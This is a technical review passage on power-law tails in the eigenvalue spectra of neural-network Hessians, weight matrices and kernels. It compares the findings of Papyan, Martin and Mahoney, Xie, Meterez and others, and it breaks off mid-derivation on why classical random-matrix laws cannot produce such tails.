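Researchers knew that Hessian spectra had a bulk and outliers before anyone reported a power law in them. Levent Sagun and colleagues showed this pattern in 2016 and 2017, using networks small enough to analyse without large-scale approximation. One type had two hidden layers of 30 units and learned to classify points drawn from a mixture of normal distributions in 100 dimensions. It had about 4,000 to 5,500 parameters, depending on whether there were 2 or up to 50 classes. Another had a single hidden layer of 70 units and learned to recognise handwritten digits. According to Papyan, histograms of the eigenvalues showed a bulk and a few large outliers, and the number of outliers often equalled the number of classes. Sagun and colleagues claimed that the architecture affects the bulk and that the outliers depend on the data.

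They also suggested that the residual term R might be close to zero. R weights the curvature by derivatives of the loss, some positive and some negative. If these derivatives are unrelated to the curvature, the products mostly cancel over many examples, and the Hessian nearly equals G.

### Where the outliers and the bulk come from

Papyan tested these ideas on networks thousands of times larger. He trained VGG11 and ResNet18 on digits, clothing images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10 to 5,000 images per class. For each combination he tried 100 initial learning rates and kept the one that gave the lowest final test error, so his spectra come from well-tuned networks.

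He then estimated the spectra of the Hessian, G and R separately. In VGG11 trained on 5,000 digits per class, the Hessian's outliers also appeared in G, at about the same positions, and R had none. Most of the Hessian's bulk came from R. On CIFAR-10, G grew until the training error stopped falling quickly, and then shrank until it was negligible compared with R. This is the opposite of what Sagun and colleagues had suggested.

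R does not vanish faster than G partly because of the cross-entropy loss. When the network gives the right class a probability of 1 − ε, the first derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, which weight R, and the second derivatives, which weight G, are both of size ε. The two terms therefore shrink together. With squared loss the second derivatives are constant, so only R shrinks with the error.

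The eigenvalues in the Hessian's upper tail, just below the outliers, came from R on the training images and from G on the test images, where the bulk of G was about as large as that of R. A tail exponent measured on training data may therefore describe a different matrix from one measured on test data, even for the same network.

Papyan also explained the structure of G. For each image of class c and each possible class c′, he defined a gradient, roughly the one the image would produce if its label were c′. G is an average of the outer products of these gradients, weighted by the probability that the network gives to c′. The gradients form C² groups, one for each pair (c, c′), and their variation has three levels:

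- The average gradients of the C classes differ from zero, which produces the C outliers.
- The averages of the groups within a class differ from one another, which produces about C² − 2C smaller eigenvalues.
- Individual images differ from the average of their group, which produces the rest.

With ten classes, this decomposition gives 10 outliers, about 80 eigenvalues from the pairs, and the rest of the spectrum. For VGG11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class, subtracting the first part from G removed the outliers, and subtracting each of the others removed one of two separate bulks. The two bulks moved apart during training and closer together as the training set grew. So the spectrum of G had steps when there were few images, and a smooth tail would be more likely with many.

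### A power law in the residual term

The power law Papyan reported, with the β of 2.7 or 2.2 discussed earlier, describes only R. He computed R on test data for VGG11 trained on 1,351 digits per class.

The spectrum of R is symmetric about zero, like Wigner's semicircle, but it has no sharp edge. He concluded that neither the semicircle nor any other classical law could have produced it. This conclusion contradicts Pennington and Bahri's model of the loss surface, which treats R as a Wigner matrix.

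The exponent is weaker evidence about the Hessian itself. G has no negative eigenvalues, so the Hessian's negative tail must come from R, and Papyan's fit probably describes that side reasonably well. But in the network trained on 5,000 digits per class, the positive tail of the test Hessian came mostly from G, for which he gave no exponent. One network trained on handwritten digits also doesn't show how general the result is.

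### The largest eigenvalues of small classifiers

Xie and colleagues fitted the spectrum of the full Hessian for LeNet trained on the same four datasets. Their estimates of β ranged from 1.91 to 1.99, which corresponds to a rank exponent s between 1.01 and 1.10.

Untrained LeNets had no power law, as the goodness-of-fit results above showed. Comparing them with trained LeNets gives the best evidence in the paper, because the architecture and fitting procedure are the same. The comparison suggests that the tail in the trained network isn't built into LeNet's architecture or an artefact of the fit.

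The choice of optimiser also changed the exponent. Across the 11 optimisers, the β values correspond to s between 1.01 and 1.20, which puts the thousandth eigenvalue between about 1/1,060 and 1/4,100 of the largest. Xie and colleagues repeated the fits with different batch sizes (the number of examples per training step), network widths and numbers of training examples. They limit the claim to well-trained networks, and some of their less clear-cut cases fail under the corrected threshold.

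Because the fit includes the outliers, the number of classes affects what it measures. If Papyan's three levels also hold for LeNet, then with 100 classes the first 100 eigenvalues are outliers and the next 9,800 come from pairs of classes. None of the 1,000 fitted eigenvalues would then come from variation between individual images, whereas about 900 of them would on the digits. Similar exponents in the two cases would mean that different parts of the gradient's structure decay at similar rates, which a single mechanism would have to explain. This is conjecture, because nobody has split LeNet's Hessian in this way.

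### Who reported it first

In 2022, Xie and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to show that the Hessian spectra of well-trained networks follow simple power laws. In 2025, Tang and colleagues, a group that includes Xie, claimed to be the first to report a power-law structure in well-trained networks, including language models.

Papyan's result is earlier than both, dating from 2019 at the latest. The slides of his 2019 talk, *Measuring the Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians*, list "Tail of bulk follows power law" among his findings. They show VGG11 trained on 2,599 digits per class, so he had looked at the tail for more than one size of training set. His paper first appeared in November 2018, and its revised version discusses the power law and cites work from 2019.

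Papyan fitted straight lines to the spectrum of R for one network on one dataset, while Xie and colleagues fitted the spectrum of the full Hessian by maximum likelihood on several datasets and tested the fit. They have a good case for being the first to report power-law tails in the full Hessian, but not in Hessian spectra generally. Papyan pointed to a possible link with *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, which had already reported heavy tails in trained weights.

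### Does the power law predict generalisation?

Tang and colleagues also claimed, in their abstract in the conference proceedings, that the power-law structure of a given language model "can effectively predict generalization during training". They were more cautious in a copy of the abstract on a ByteDance research site, dated 27 June 2025, writing that the structure "can often predict generalization during training in some occasions".

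The versions also differ on conventional sharpness measures, which often work well for image classifiers. In the proceedings, Tang and colleagues call these measures "nearly useless" for language models, while in the ByteDance copy they write that the measures "largely fail". In the plain-language summary on the conference's site, they leave out the prediction claim and say only that the power law relates to optimisation, generalisation and overparameterisation (having more parameters than needed to fit the data).

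Neither abstract gives an exponent, a correlation or the number of models. "Effectively" and "often ... in some occasions" could describe very different success rates, so the stronger word, "effectively", is a poor basis for using the exponent as a diagnostic.

The correlation is reported "during training", and many quantities, including the number of steps taken, change steadily as a model trains and so will correlate with its test loss. A harder test would be whether the exponent correctly ranks models with the same training loss but different test losses.

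Zhang, Sun and Liu's *Rényi Sharpness* gives some independent support for looking at the shape of the spectrum. They found that existing sharpness measures correlate with generalisation less strongly than researchers expected, and sometimes in the wrong direction. They argue that the unevenness of the Hessian's eigenvalues matters more than their average or maximum. A larger rank exponent means a more uneven spectrum, so their argument is compatible with the exponent being important. But a spectrum can be very uneven without following a power law, so evidence that unevenness matters is not evidence for a power law.

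### A language model's head and tail

A language model predicts the next token from a fixed vocabulary, so it is a classifier with one class per token. If the pattern from image classifiers carries over, the model's Hessian should have about as many large eigenvalues as the vocabulary has tokens. Meterez and colleagues found such a group, which they call the head, in their 150-million-parameter model.

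The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on 3 billion tokens of web text. They built a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens so that the layers that read and write tokens would hold 10% of the parameters, as in many larger models. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, those layers would have held 40%. The researchers trained with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences and measured spectra after 10%, 50% and 100% of training.

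The model was trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. This rescaling changes the effective curvature, so Meterez and colleagues estimated four spectra at each point, those of G and the full Hessian, each with and without the rescaling. They estimated 36 spectra in all.

With batches of 1 and 64, the spectrum split into a head and a tail near rank 8,192, the size of the vocabulary. The head's eigenvectors lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a score for each token. The researchers connect this to neural collapse, in which a classifier's internal representations of each class tend to gather around a single point.

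This effect disappeared with batches of 1,024. The researchers suggest that neural collapse aligns the unembedding layer's curvature with individual parameters. Adam can cancel this curvature completely when batches are large, but only its square root when batches are small. The size of the head in a rescaled spectrum therefore depends on how the model was trained as well as on the vocabulary.

The tail was much more regular, and its eigenvectors were spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in each. The rank exponents given earlier, 0.96 for G and 0.65 for the Hessian, held for every batch size, with and without Adam's rescaling. The spectra changed little between the middle and the end of training.

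Adam does not change the exponent, which is surprising because it multiplies different parameters by very different factors. This may be because each of the tail's eigenvectors involves parameters from every layer. Rescaling might then multiply all their eigenvalues by a similar average factor, which would move the tail up or down without changing its slope.

Adam did create new outliers. With batches of 1,024, the rescaled Hessian had extreme eigenvalues of both signs, and the negative ones were much larger in magnitude. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the layers that feed each block's hidden units. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is units that almost never activate. The gradients of such units are nearly always zero, so Adam divides by a number close to zero and the rescaled curvature becomes very large.

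These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of Tang and colleagues' claim. If the tail exponent is the same for every batch size and the same halfway through training as at the end, it cannot be used to distinguish a checkpoint that generalises well from one that generalises less well. A predictor of generalisation would have to use something else, such as the head of the spectrum, its overall scale or the early part of training. The conflict is not direct, because the two groups may have fitted different parts of the spectrum in different models.

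### How much of the loss lies in the tail

Meterez and colleagues also measured how much the tail matters for training. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the amount that training could still remove along the eigenvector u_i would be

(u_i · ∇L)² / (2λ_i)

A small eigenvalue in the denominator can make the removable loss along an eigenvector large even where the gradient is small. Lanczos was run from the gradient instead of a random vector, which shows how the gradient is distributed over the eigenvectors. The removable loss per eigenvector fell only as i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2) for the rescaled G, where i is the rank, and as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.6) for the rescaled Hessian.

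This decline is so slow that, if it held from the first eigenvector to the ten-millionth, between 60% and 87% of the removable loss would lie beyond the first million. Theories of scaling laws commonly assume an exponent above 1, which would put most of the removable loss in the first few directions. With the measured values, the theory instead predicts that the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks roughly as one over the number of tokens, a rate set by gradient noise. Fits to nearly all of the best-tuned runs gave that rate.

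The quadratic approximation behind this calculation worked well late in training, when a model built from G at one checkpoint could predict the further fall in the loss to within 10% for most of the next tenth of training. Before the halfway point, it usually failed almost at once. The approximation uses G and leaves out R, so the exponent that matters for these predictions is 0.96, not 0.65.

### The exponents on one scale

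Granziol and Juarev's spectra of much larger language models are too coarse to give a tail exponent. The other measurements follow, converted to both exponents.

| Study | Matrix | Network and data | Part fitted | β | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papyan, linear smoothing | R, test data | VGG11, digits | part of the spectrum | 2.7 | 0.59 |
| Papyan, logarithmic smoothing | R, test data | VGG11, digits | part of the spectrum | 2.2 | 0.83 |
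| Xie and colleagues | Hessian | LeNet, four datasets | ranks 1 to 1,000 | 1.91 to 1.99 | 1.01 to 1.10 |
| Xie and colleagues | Hessian | LeNet, digits, 11 optimisers | ranks 1 to 1,000 | 1.83 to 1.99 | 1.01 to 1.20 |
| Xie and colleagues | Hessian | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ranks 1 to 50 | 2.15 | 0.87 |
| Meterez and colleagues | G | language model, web text | ranks 10⁵ to 10⁷ | 2.04 | 0.96 |
| Meterez and colleagues | Hessian | language model, web text | ranks 10⁵ to 10⁷ | 2.54 | 0.65 |

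Some of the differences are not evidence that the networks themselves differ. Papyan's two values describe the same matrix, so they differ because of the estimation. ResNet18 differs from LeNet on the digits by 0.16 in β, which is one standard error of the ResNet18 fit. Across the four datasets, β differs by at most 0.08, half the range that changing the optimiser produced on the digits alone.

The gap between LeNet's Hessian (s near 1) and the language model's (s = 0.65) is larger, but the two fits cover different regions of the spectrum. The LeNet fit runs from the outliers to rank 1,000, while the language model's begins at rank 10⁵, well past the head. Meterez and colleagues found that the spectra of G and the Hessian agreed in the head without rescaling but diverged further down. A fit to the largest eigenvalues of either matrix might therefore measure the decay of G. If so, LeNet's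 1.01 corresponds to the language model's 0.96 for G.

Papyan's results complicate this reading. In his VGG11, trained for hundreds of passes over the same images, the upper tail of the Hessian came from G on test data but from R on training data. The language model saw each part of its text about once, so it should resemble the test case. LeNet may resemble either one. It is small enough that computing G and R separately would be easy, and this would settle the question.

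The difference between G and the Hessian in the language model is the most convincing one in the table because both spectra come from the same checkpoints, text, ranks and method. If the two spectra agreed at rank 10⁵, the Hessian's eigenvalue at rank 10⁷ would be about four times that of G. Only R can account for the extra curvature.

R could flatten the rank plot. When two unrelated matrices with power-law tails are added, the number of eigenvalues above a large λ is roughly the total of their separate counts. For G the count grows as λ^(−1.04) as λ falls. If the count for R grows faster, as λ^(−1.2) to λ^(−1.7) by Papyan's two fits, R dominates at small λ even if G dominates at large λ. The Hessian's tail would then bend from the slope of G towards that of R. The Hessian's measured rank-plot exponent, 0.65, lies between Papyan's two values for R, 0.59 and 0.83.

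The match may be a coincidence, because it compares an image classifier with a language model. In the language model, the Hessian's exponent is also the less certain of the two, because its error bands are wider and a bend is hard to see over so short a range. If there is a bend, 0.65 is an average over it, and a fit to other ranks would give a different value. A deep Lanczos run on R alone, at the same checkpoints, would be a direct check.

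## Power-law tails reported in weight and kernel matrices

Weight matrices are much easier to measure than the Hessian. The largest in AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, has 9,216 rows and 4,096 columns, so WᵀW has 4,096 eigenvalues. An ordinary computer can find all of them exactly, without the errors of Lanczos quadrature or smoothing. Training begins from independent random weights, so the initial spectrum of (1/N)WᵀW, for a matrix with N rows and M columns, follows the Marchenko–Pastur law with q = M/N. Any later departure from that law comes from training.

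The drawback is that each matrix has few eigenvalues. The final layer of a classifier with 1,000 classes has at most 1,000 non-zero eigenvalues, and only some of them are in the tail.

### From a random bulk to a heavy tail

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney began a systematic study of these spectra in 2018. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, they describe a trained weight matrix as random noise plus a signal learned from the data, and sort spectra into six types, which they call "5+1 phases".

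| Phase | Spectrum of WᵀW |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Marchenko–Pastur with a sharp edge |
| Bleeding-out | Marchenko–Pastur, with a few eigenvalues at or just past the edge |
| Bulk+spikes | Marchenko–Pastur bulk, with a few eigenvalues far outside it |
| Bulk-decay | a bulk that fades into a tail, with no clear edge |
| Heavy-tailed | a tail throughout, with no good Marchenko–Pastur fit |
| Rank-collapse | a large share of eigenvalues at zero |

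A random-like layer may still have learned something, because a signal below the spike threshold leaves no outlier in the spectrum. Martin and Mahoney order the phases by the ratio of the fitted bulk's edge to the largest eigenvalue. This ratio is 1 for a random matrix, and they set it to 0 when no Marchenko–Pastur law fits.

LeNet5, a small network from the 1990s retrained on handwritten digits, is an example of bulk+spikes. Its first fully connected layer has 500 eigenvalues. The bulk ends near 3.5, a thin shelf extends to 5, and separate spikes reach about 25, so the ratio of the bulk edge to the largest eigenvalue is about 0.14. AlexNet's first fully connected layer has eigenvalues up to about 30, but its bulk runs into the tail without a visible edge. For AlexNet's second fully connected layer, no good fit was found even when both σ and q were adjusted. The fits were judged by eye, so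 the borders between phases are partly subjective.

They also moved a miniature AlexNet through the phases, training it on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes from 500 down to 2. As the batch size shrank, the spectra of the fully connected layers changed from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. An extreme penalty on large weights produced rank collapse. Because the architecture and data stayed the same, the experiment is good evidence that training creates the tail. It is weaker evidence that the tail improves accuracy, since batch size could affect the two separately.

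### The fitted exponents

Martin and Mahoney fitted exponents to 24 fully connected layers from ImageNet classifiers and 82 from language-processing models. More than 80% had a density exponent β between 2 and 4, and nearly all the others were below 6. AlexNet's three layers had exponents of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. In the ImageNet models, either a power law or a truncated power law always fitted better than an exponential, a stretched exponential or a log-normal. The truncated power law fitted best in 10 of the 18 layers from the VGG family of classifiers.

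The evidence for a power law is stronger in some layers than in others. AlexNet's second layer has 4,096 eigenvalues and β = 2.25, so a power law through all of them would span a factor of nearly 800 in λ. The final layers of the ResNet classifiers have at most 1,000 eigenvalues and β near 3.5, so a power law would span a factor of at most about 16. That range is too short to rule out a density that curves on log-log axes.

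The goodness of fit also varies. For AlexNet's first layer, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.053. Using the threshold corrected for a fitted exponent, the power law fails the test at the 5% level if more than about 430 of the layer's 4,096 eigenvalues lie above the cutoff. Martin and Mahoney's table lists the distances but not the number of eigenvalues above each cutoff.

*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) extended the fits to hundreds of published models and to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image. In the VGG networks, β rises from about 2 near the input to about 5 in the last convolutional layers, then falls to between 2 and 2.5 in the fully connected layers. In ResNet152, it stays near 2 until close to the output. In DenseNet models, it varies erratically, with some layers near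 8. The fitting method is unreliable at such high values, so they show only that the tail is light. The exponent therefore varies within a network, and its average over layers depends heavily on the architecture.

### Heavy-tailed eigenvalues without heavy-tailed weights

Hodgkinson and colleagues report that a few huge weights do not explain these results, because in modern networks the eigenvalues are heavy-tailed but the individual weights are not. Huge weights could in principle have been the explanation, since a matrix with independent heavy-tailed entries has a heavy-tailed spectrum.

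We can build such a matrix by putting singular values that follow a power law on the diagonal of a matrix Σ, then multiplying Σ by random orthogonal matrices on both sides to get W = UΣVᵀ. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squares of these singular values. Each entry of W is a sum of many products of small random numbers, so very large entries are exponentially rare, but the spectrum still follows the power law exactly. The tail comes from correlations among the weights, and shuffling the entries would destroy it.

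### Evidence that most of the spectrum stays random

Thamm and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a similar set of networks. They trained fully connected networks and a miniature AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The fully connected networks fitted every training image but classified 55% to 56% of test images correctly, while the miniature AlexNet reached 78.5%. Thamm and colleagues also analysed published versions of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, which have ImageNet accuracies of 57.1%, 67.6% and 71.8%.

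One layer of a fully connected network had 512 singular values. After training, most of them still followed a Marchenko–Pastur law, with parameters close to their initial values, and a few larger ones lay outside it. Martin and Mahoney call this pattern a bulk with spikes.

They then tested the gaps between neighbouring singular values, after dividing out the local density. The gaps were consistent with Wigner's formula at the 5% level in every layer except AlexNet's first fully connected one, where p was 0.014. One failure among so many tests is about what chance would produce. They also fitted a formula with a parameter that equals 0 for independent values and 1 for full random-matrix repulsion, and their estimates ranged from 0.85 to 1.05.

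In a third test, Thamm and colleagues examined the eigenvectors of WᵀW. In a random matrix, the entries of each eigenvector follow a normal distribution. In the large pretrained networks, this held for eigenvectors associated with small and intermediate singular values but failed for those associated with the largest. They concluded that a trained layer stores what it has learned in a few directions.

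The gap test does not contradict Martin and Mahoney, because a matrix can have both random-matrix spacings and a power-law density. The results are harder to reconcile with the model of Hodgkinson and colleagues, in which heavier tails come with weaker repulsion. However, most of the gaps lie in the bulk, so the test provides little evidence about repulsion in the tail.

Thamm and colleagues disagree directly with Martin and Mahoney about the tail. Their Hill plots showed no long flat stretch for a fully connected network, the miniature AlexNet or AlexNet itself. VGG19 came closest to having one, but its tail steepens at the largest eigenvalues. The small networks are weak tests because they have few singular values outside the bulk, but AlexNet is one of Martin and Mahoney's main examples. Thamm and colleagues accept that the spectra are heavy-tailed, but they regard a fitted exponent as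 a heuristic for comparing spectra, not a real property of the tail.

The two groups' findings on VGG19 agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. Martin and Mahoney fitted the same layer, the third fully connected one, in another published copy of the network and found that a truncated power law with β = 2.07 fitted best. Such a law steepens at large eigenvalues, as Thamm and colleagues observed.

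Later work by Hodgkinson, Mahoney and colleagues also favours truncation, modelling trained weight matrices with an exponentially truncated power law. This accounts for the missing plateau, but a single exponent no longer describes the whole tail.

### Does the exponent predict quality?

Martin and Mahoney's theory predicts that better models have smaller exponents. If so, a user could judge a published model without training or test data. Martin and colleagues tested the prediction on families of image classifiers with known accuracy. Their main measure multiplies each layer's β by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages over the layers. The table shows the share of the variation in test error that a straight-line fit explains, both for this measure and for the average logarithm of the largest eigenvalue alone.

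| Family | Models | Largest eigenvalue alone | Weighted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet, second collection | 19 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The exponent helps for the ResNets but not for the other two families. Much of the weighted measure's success may therefore come from the size of the weights.

GPT and GPT-2 small, two language models from OpenAI, have the same number of layers, but GPT-2 small was trained on more and better data. The weighted exponent was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT-2 small, which wrongly ranks GPT as the better model. Martin and colleagues traced this to unusually small largest eigenvalues in some of GPT's layers. The unweighted exponents gave the expected order, since many of GPT's were far above 6. The researchers chose between the two measures after seeing the results, so this comparison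 is weak support for the theory.

A network's accuracy can be predicted from its weights without fitting a power law. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used simple statistics of the weights to rank small image classifiers from a collection of 120,000 by accuracy, with an R² above 0.98.

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, repeated the comparison on the original models and on newer weights from the same software library. They computed the measure's rank correlation with accuracy, which is −1 if the measure falls whenever accuracy rises. The theory predicts that all the correlations are negative.

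| Measure | Original models | Newer vision models |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | −0.89 | 0.35 |
| Weighted exponent | −0.87 | 0.53 |
| Exponent alone | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Free energy | 0.48 | −0.71 |

The weighted exponent worked on the original models but had the wrong sign on the newer ones. The exponent alone had the wrong sign on both. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned the newer weights so heavily that the old measures no longer apply.

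### The free-energy measure

The last row of the table shows Wilson and colleagues' replacement. They treat a network as features Φ, the activations that feed its final layer, followed by that layer's weights W. They then ask how probable the training labels Y would be, given Φ, if W were drawn at random. The free energy is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower value is better.

Computing it would normally require the training data. They assume squared loss and final weights that are the smallest ones fitting the labels exactly. The features can then be recovered from the labels and weights, and the terms that depend only on the labels cancel when two models share a dataset. For a layer with m outputs, whose matrix WᵀW has eigenvalues λ_i, this leaves

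F = (c/2m) Σλ_i − (1/2m) Σ ln λ_i + ½ ln(2π/c)

where c sets the expected size of the random weights. The value of c that minimises F is m/Σλ_i, which gives

F = constant + ½ ln(arithmetic mean of λ / geometric mean of λ)

The two means are equal when all the eigenvalues are equal, so an even spectrum scores better on F. For 1,000 eigenvalues that follow an exact power law, the second term is 0.51 at β = 2 and 0.09 at β = 3, so the heavier tail scores worse. This is the opposite of the original claim that smaller exponents mean better models.

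Wilson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They assume that the weights follow HTMP, the heavy-tailed generalisation of Marchenko–Pastur, and find that F is lowest in the limit where HTMP becomes the Marchenko–Pastur law. They note that random weights cannot fit a real training set, so a trained network can only approach this limit. On this account, a good network has a heavy tail because fitting the data requires one, and should otherwise stay as close to Marchenko–Pastur as possible.

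The correlation of −0.71 is for vision models without dropout before the final layer. It is 0.00 for models with dropout there and 0.14 for vision transformers. For language models, the correlation with benchmark accuracy was −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters. These results are less certain than they look, because with only six models, a correlation of at least 0.77 in either direction arises by chance about one time in ten. Larger models in a series also tend to score better, so any quantity that changes steadily with size would correlate with accuracy.

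Wilson and colleagues also followed the free energy during training, and its correlation with test error was above 0.9 in both image classifiers and Pythia models. For the image classifiers, however, they set c using the epoch with the lowest test error. When they recalculated c at each epoch from the weights alone, the correlation was poor. As they acknowledge, developers therefore cannot yet use the measure to decide when to stop training an image classifier.

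### An optimiser designed around the tail

In *HTMuon*, Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the theory to modify Muon, an optimiser used to train large language models such as Kimi K2. At each step, Muon takes a running average of the gradient for a weight matrix, writes it as UΣVᵀ, and replaces it with approximately UVᵀ. This makes all the singular values roughly 1, so every direction gets roughly the same weight. Pang and colleagues argue that this amplifies noisy directions and gives the trained weights a lighter tail.

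HTMuon uses UΣ^pVᵀ instead, with p = 0.125. Setting p = 0 gives Muon, and p = 1 gives ordinary gradient descent with momentum. The change to Muon is small at p = 0.125, because singular values that span a factor of 1,000 in the averaged gradient span a factor of only 2.4 in the update.

The trained weights had lower fitted exponents in most layers, and the language models had lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token).

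| Language model | Muon | HTMuon |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| 135 million | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| 350 million | 16.81 | 16.79 |
| 1 billion | 14.33 | 14.17 |

To save time, Pang and colleagues used HTMuon's rule only at every fifth step for the largest model. The gains are smaller for the two larger models, and the team did not test models with more than 1 billion parameters.

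This is better evidence than a correlation between published models, because the experimenters changed the update themselves. It still does not isolate the effect of the tail, because HTMuon also reduces the contribution of noisy directions and makes the weights smaller, and either could improve the model. Pang and colleagues ran a partial control that replaced the singular values of each update with a fixed power law, regardless of their original sizes. That version beat Muon but not HTMuon, so a heavy-tailed update helped, and keeping the original information about each direction helped more.

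### Kernel and activation matrices

Hodgkinson and colleagues measured the neural tangent kernel for VGG11, ResNet9 and ResNet18. They used 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, before and after training. They report a power law at the top of the spectrum and a different shape near zero, the inverse-gamma law:

p(λ) ≈ Cλ^a e^(−b/λ) as λ approaches 0

The exponential factor makes very small eigenvalues extremely rare, falling to about 0.00005 at λ = b/10, but it does not create a sharp lower edge. The Marchenko–Pastur density instead has a hard lower edge or, at q = 1, grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

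This shape affects the slowest part of training. The kernel's eigenvalues are the rates at which patterns of error decay, so the share of patterns that take longer than a time T to decay would shrink roughly as e^(−bT). However, the sample is small, and adding images can lower the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ but not raise it, so the shape near zero may depend on the number of images.

Wilson and colleagues cite work by Kumar Agrawal and others linking good generalisation to a rank exponent s near 1 in a layer's activations.

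Wilson and colleagues' exact-fit assumption also suggests how the kernel and weight spectra may be related. If every class has equally many examples, the non-zero eigenvalues of the activation kernel ΦΦᵀ are proportional to 1/λ, where λ runs over the eigenvalues of WᵀW for the final layer. Suppose that the weights follow a truncated power law at large λ. Substituting x = 1/λ turns the density λ^(−β)e^(−λ/λ_c) into

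x^(β−2) e^(−1/(λ_c x))

which is an inverse-gamma law near x = 0. The truncated tail of the weights would then appear as the lower end of the activation spectrum, and the top of the activation spectrum would depend on the smallest eigenvalues of the weights. The argument covers only the final layer of a network that fits its labels exactly, while Hodgkinson and colleagues measured a kernel that involves every layer.

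## Why the classical laws cannot produce these tails

Papyan states in a figure caption that the spectrum of R "can not originate from Wigner's semicircle law", but gives no argument for this. An argument has to rule out every way a classical matrix might get eigenvalues beyond the edge of the classical law. Such eigenvalues could be too few to affect the density, could be outliers, could come from adding two matrices, or could be an effect of finite size.

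### Ruling out the ways past the edge

Both classical densities are zero beyond a finite edge, but a density gives only the share of eigenvalues in each interval. In a matrix with ten million rows, 1,000 eigenvalues are 0.01% of the total, too small a share to show up in the limiting density. The density requires only that the entries have finite variance, but keeping the largest eigenvalue at the edge also requires a finite fourth moment (the average of the entry's fourth power). *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) states the Marchenko–Pastur law for independent entries with mean zero and a finite fourth moment.

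Suppose instead that the probability that an entry exceeds t in absolute value falls only as t^(−3), so the variance is finite but the fourth moment is infinite. In a symmetric matrix with ten million rows, about 300 entries would then each be large enough to push one eigenvalue past each edge of the spectrum. Such matrices do have tails, but their entries violate the usual assumptions.

Adding a low-rank matrix can also create eigenvalues past the edge, but no more than its rank at each edge. Let A and B be symmetric matrices, with B of rank r. The r + 1 leading eigenvectors of A + B span an (r + 1)-dimensional space. Since B has rank r, this space contains a unit vector x with Bx = 0. Then xᵀ(A + B)x equals xᵀAx, which is at most the largest eigenvalue of A. Because x is a combination of the r + 1 leading eigenvectors, xᵀ(A + B)x is also at least the (r + 1)-th largest eigenvalue of A +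 B. So at most r eigenvalues of A + B exceed the largest eigenvalue of A, and the same argument works at the lower edge.

This can account for one outlier per class but not for a tail. If the 1,000 eigenvalues that Xie and colleagues fitted all lay beyond a classical edge, the added matrix would need a rank of at least 1,000. For the language model of Meterez and colleagues, whose tail reaches rank 10⁷, it would need a rank of about 6% of the number of parameters. The theorems about spikes do not cover that many spikes. The added matrix would also have to contain the power law already, so adding it would not explain the tail.

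Free addition of a semicircle and a Marchenko–Pastur law also leaves a finite edge, as shown earlier. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022) reach a similar result without a Wigner matrix in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*. They model the Hessian on a batch of data as the true Hessian plus noise that shrinks as the batch grows. The noise need not have independent or Gaussian entries, but they assume that its eigenvectors are spread over all the parameters and that the bulk spectra of the noise and the true Hessian are both bounded. The sum then has a bounded bulk and a fixed number of outliers.

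Baskerville and colleagues assume in this model that the spectrum is bounded. They call the bound "consistent with experimental observations" of Hessian spectra, which is true, but every finite matrix has a largest eigenvalue. A power law that stops at a finite value is also bounded, so their model could accommodate a long tail in the true Hessian, but only if they assumed that tail from the start.

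Finite-size effects, the remaining possibility, are too small to explain the tails. The edge of a Wigner matrix with ten million rows blurs by only about 0.00002σ, and with Gaussian entries, the probability that the largest eigenvalue lies even 1% past the edge is about e^(−19,000). Smaller matrices have blurrier edges, but in the LeNet5 layer with 500 eigenvalues, the edge near 3.5 should still move by only roughly 1%, while the shelf of eigenvalues that Martin and Mahoney saw beyond it extends to 5.

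Granziol also concludes that finite size does not explain the tails, but his argument is weaker than the one from the small fluctuation at the edge. He cites a proof that spectra approach their limits at a rate of P^(−1/4), where P is the number of rows. For his image classifier VGG-16, which has 15.3 million parameters, this is 0.016. An error of that size in the cumulative curve would allow about 245,000 eigenvalues to be out of place, far more than the 1,000 in Xie and colleagues' fits.

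### Why a larger σ does not rescue the fit

Raising σ until the edge of the semicircle lies beyond the whole tail would give the bulk the wrong shape. In the invented matrix from the first section, 90% of the eigenvalues lie below 0.1 and the tail runs up to 10. A semicircle with its edge at 10 would have only 1.3% of its eigenvalues between −0.1 and 0.1.

With q = 10, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts 90% of the eigenvalues at zero, but the rest lie within a factor of 3.7 of one another. For the rest to span a factor of 100, like the tail of the invented matrix, q must be 1.5, and then only a third of the eigenvalues are at zero. Adding a narrow semicircle would spread out the zeros but would not fill in the tail.

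The semicircle can still look like a power law on a short enough stretch. Its density is proportional to √(4σ² − λ²), and differentiating its logarithm with respect to ln λ gives the slope on logarithmic axes:

slope = −λ²/(4σ² − λ²)

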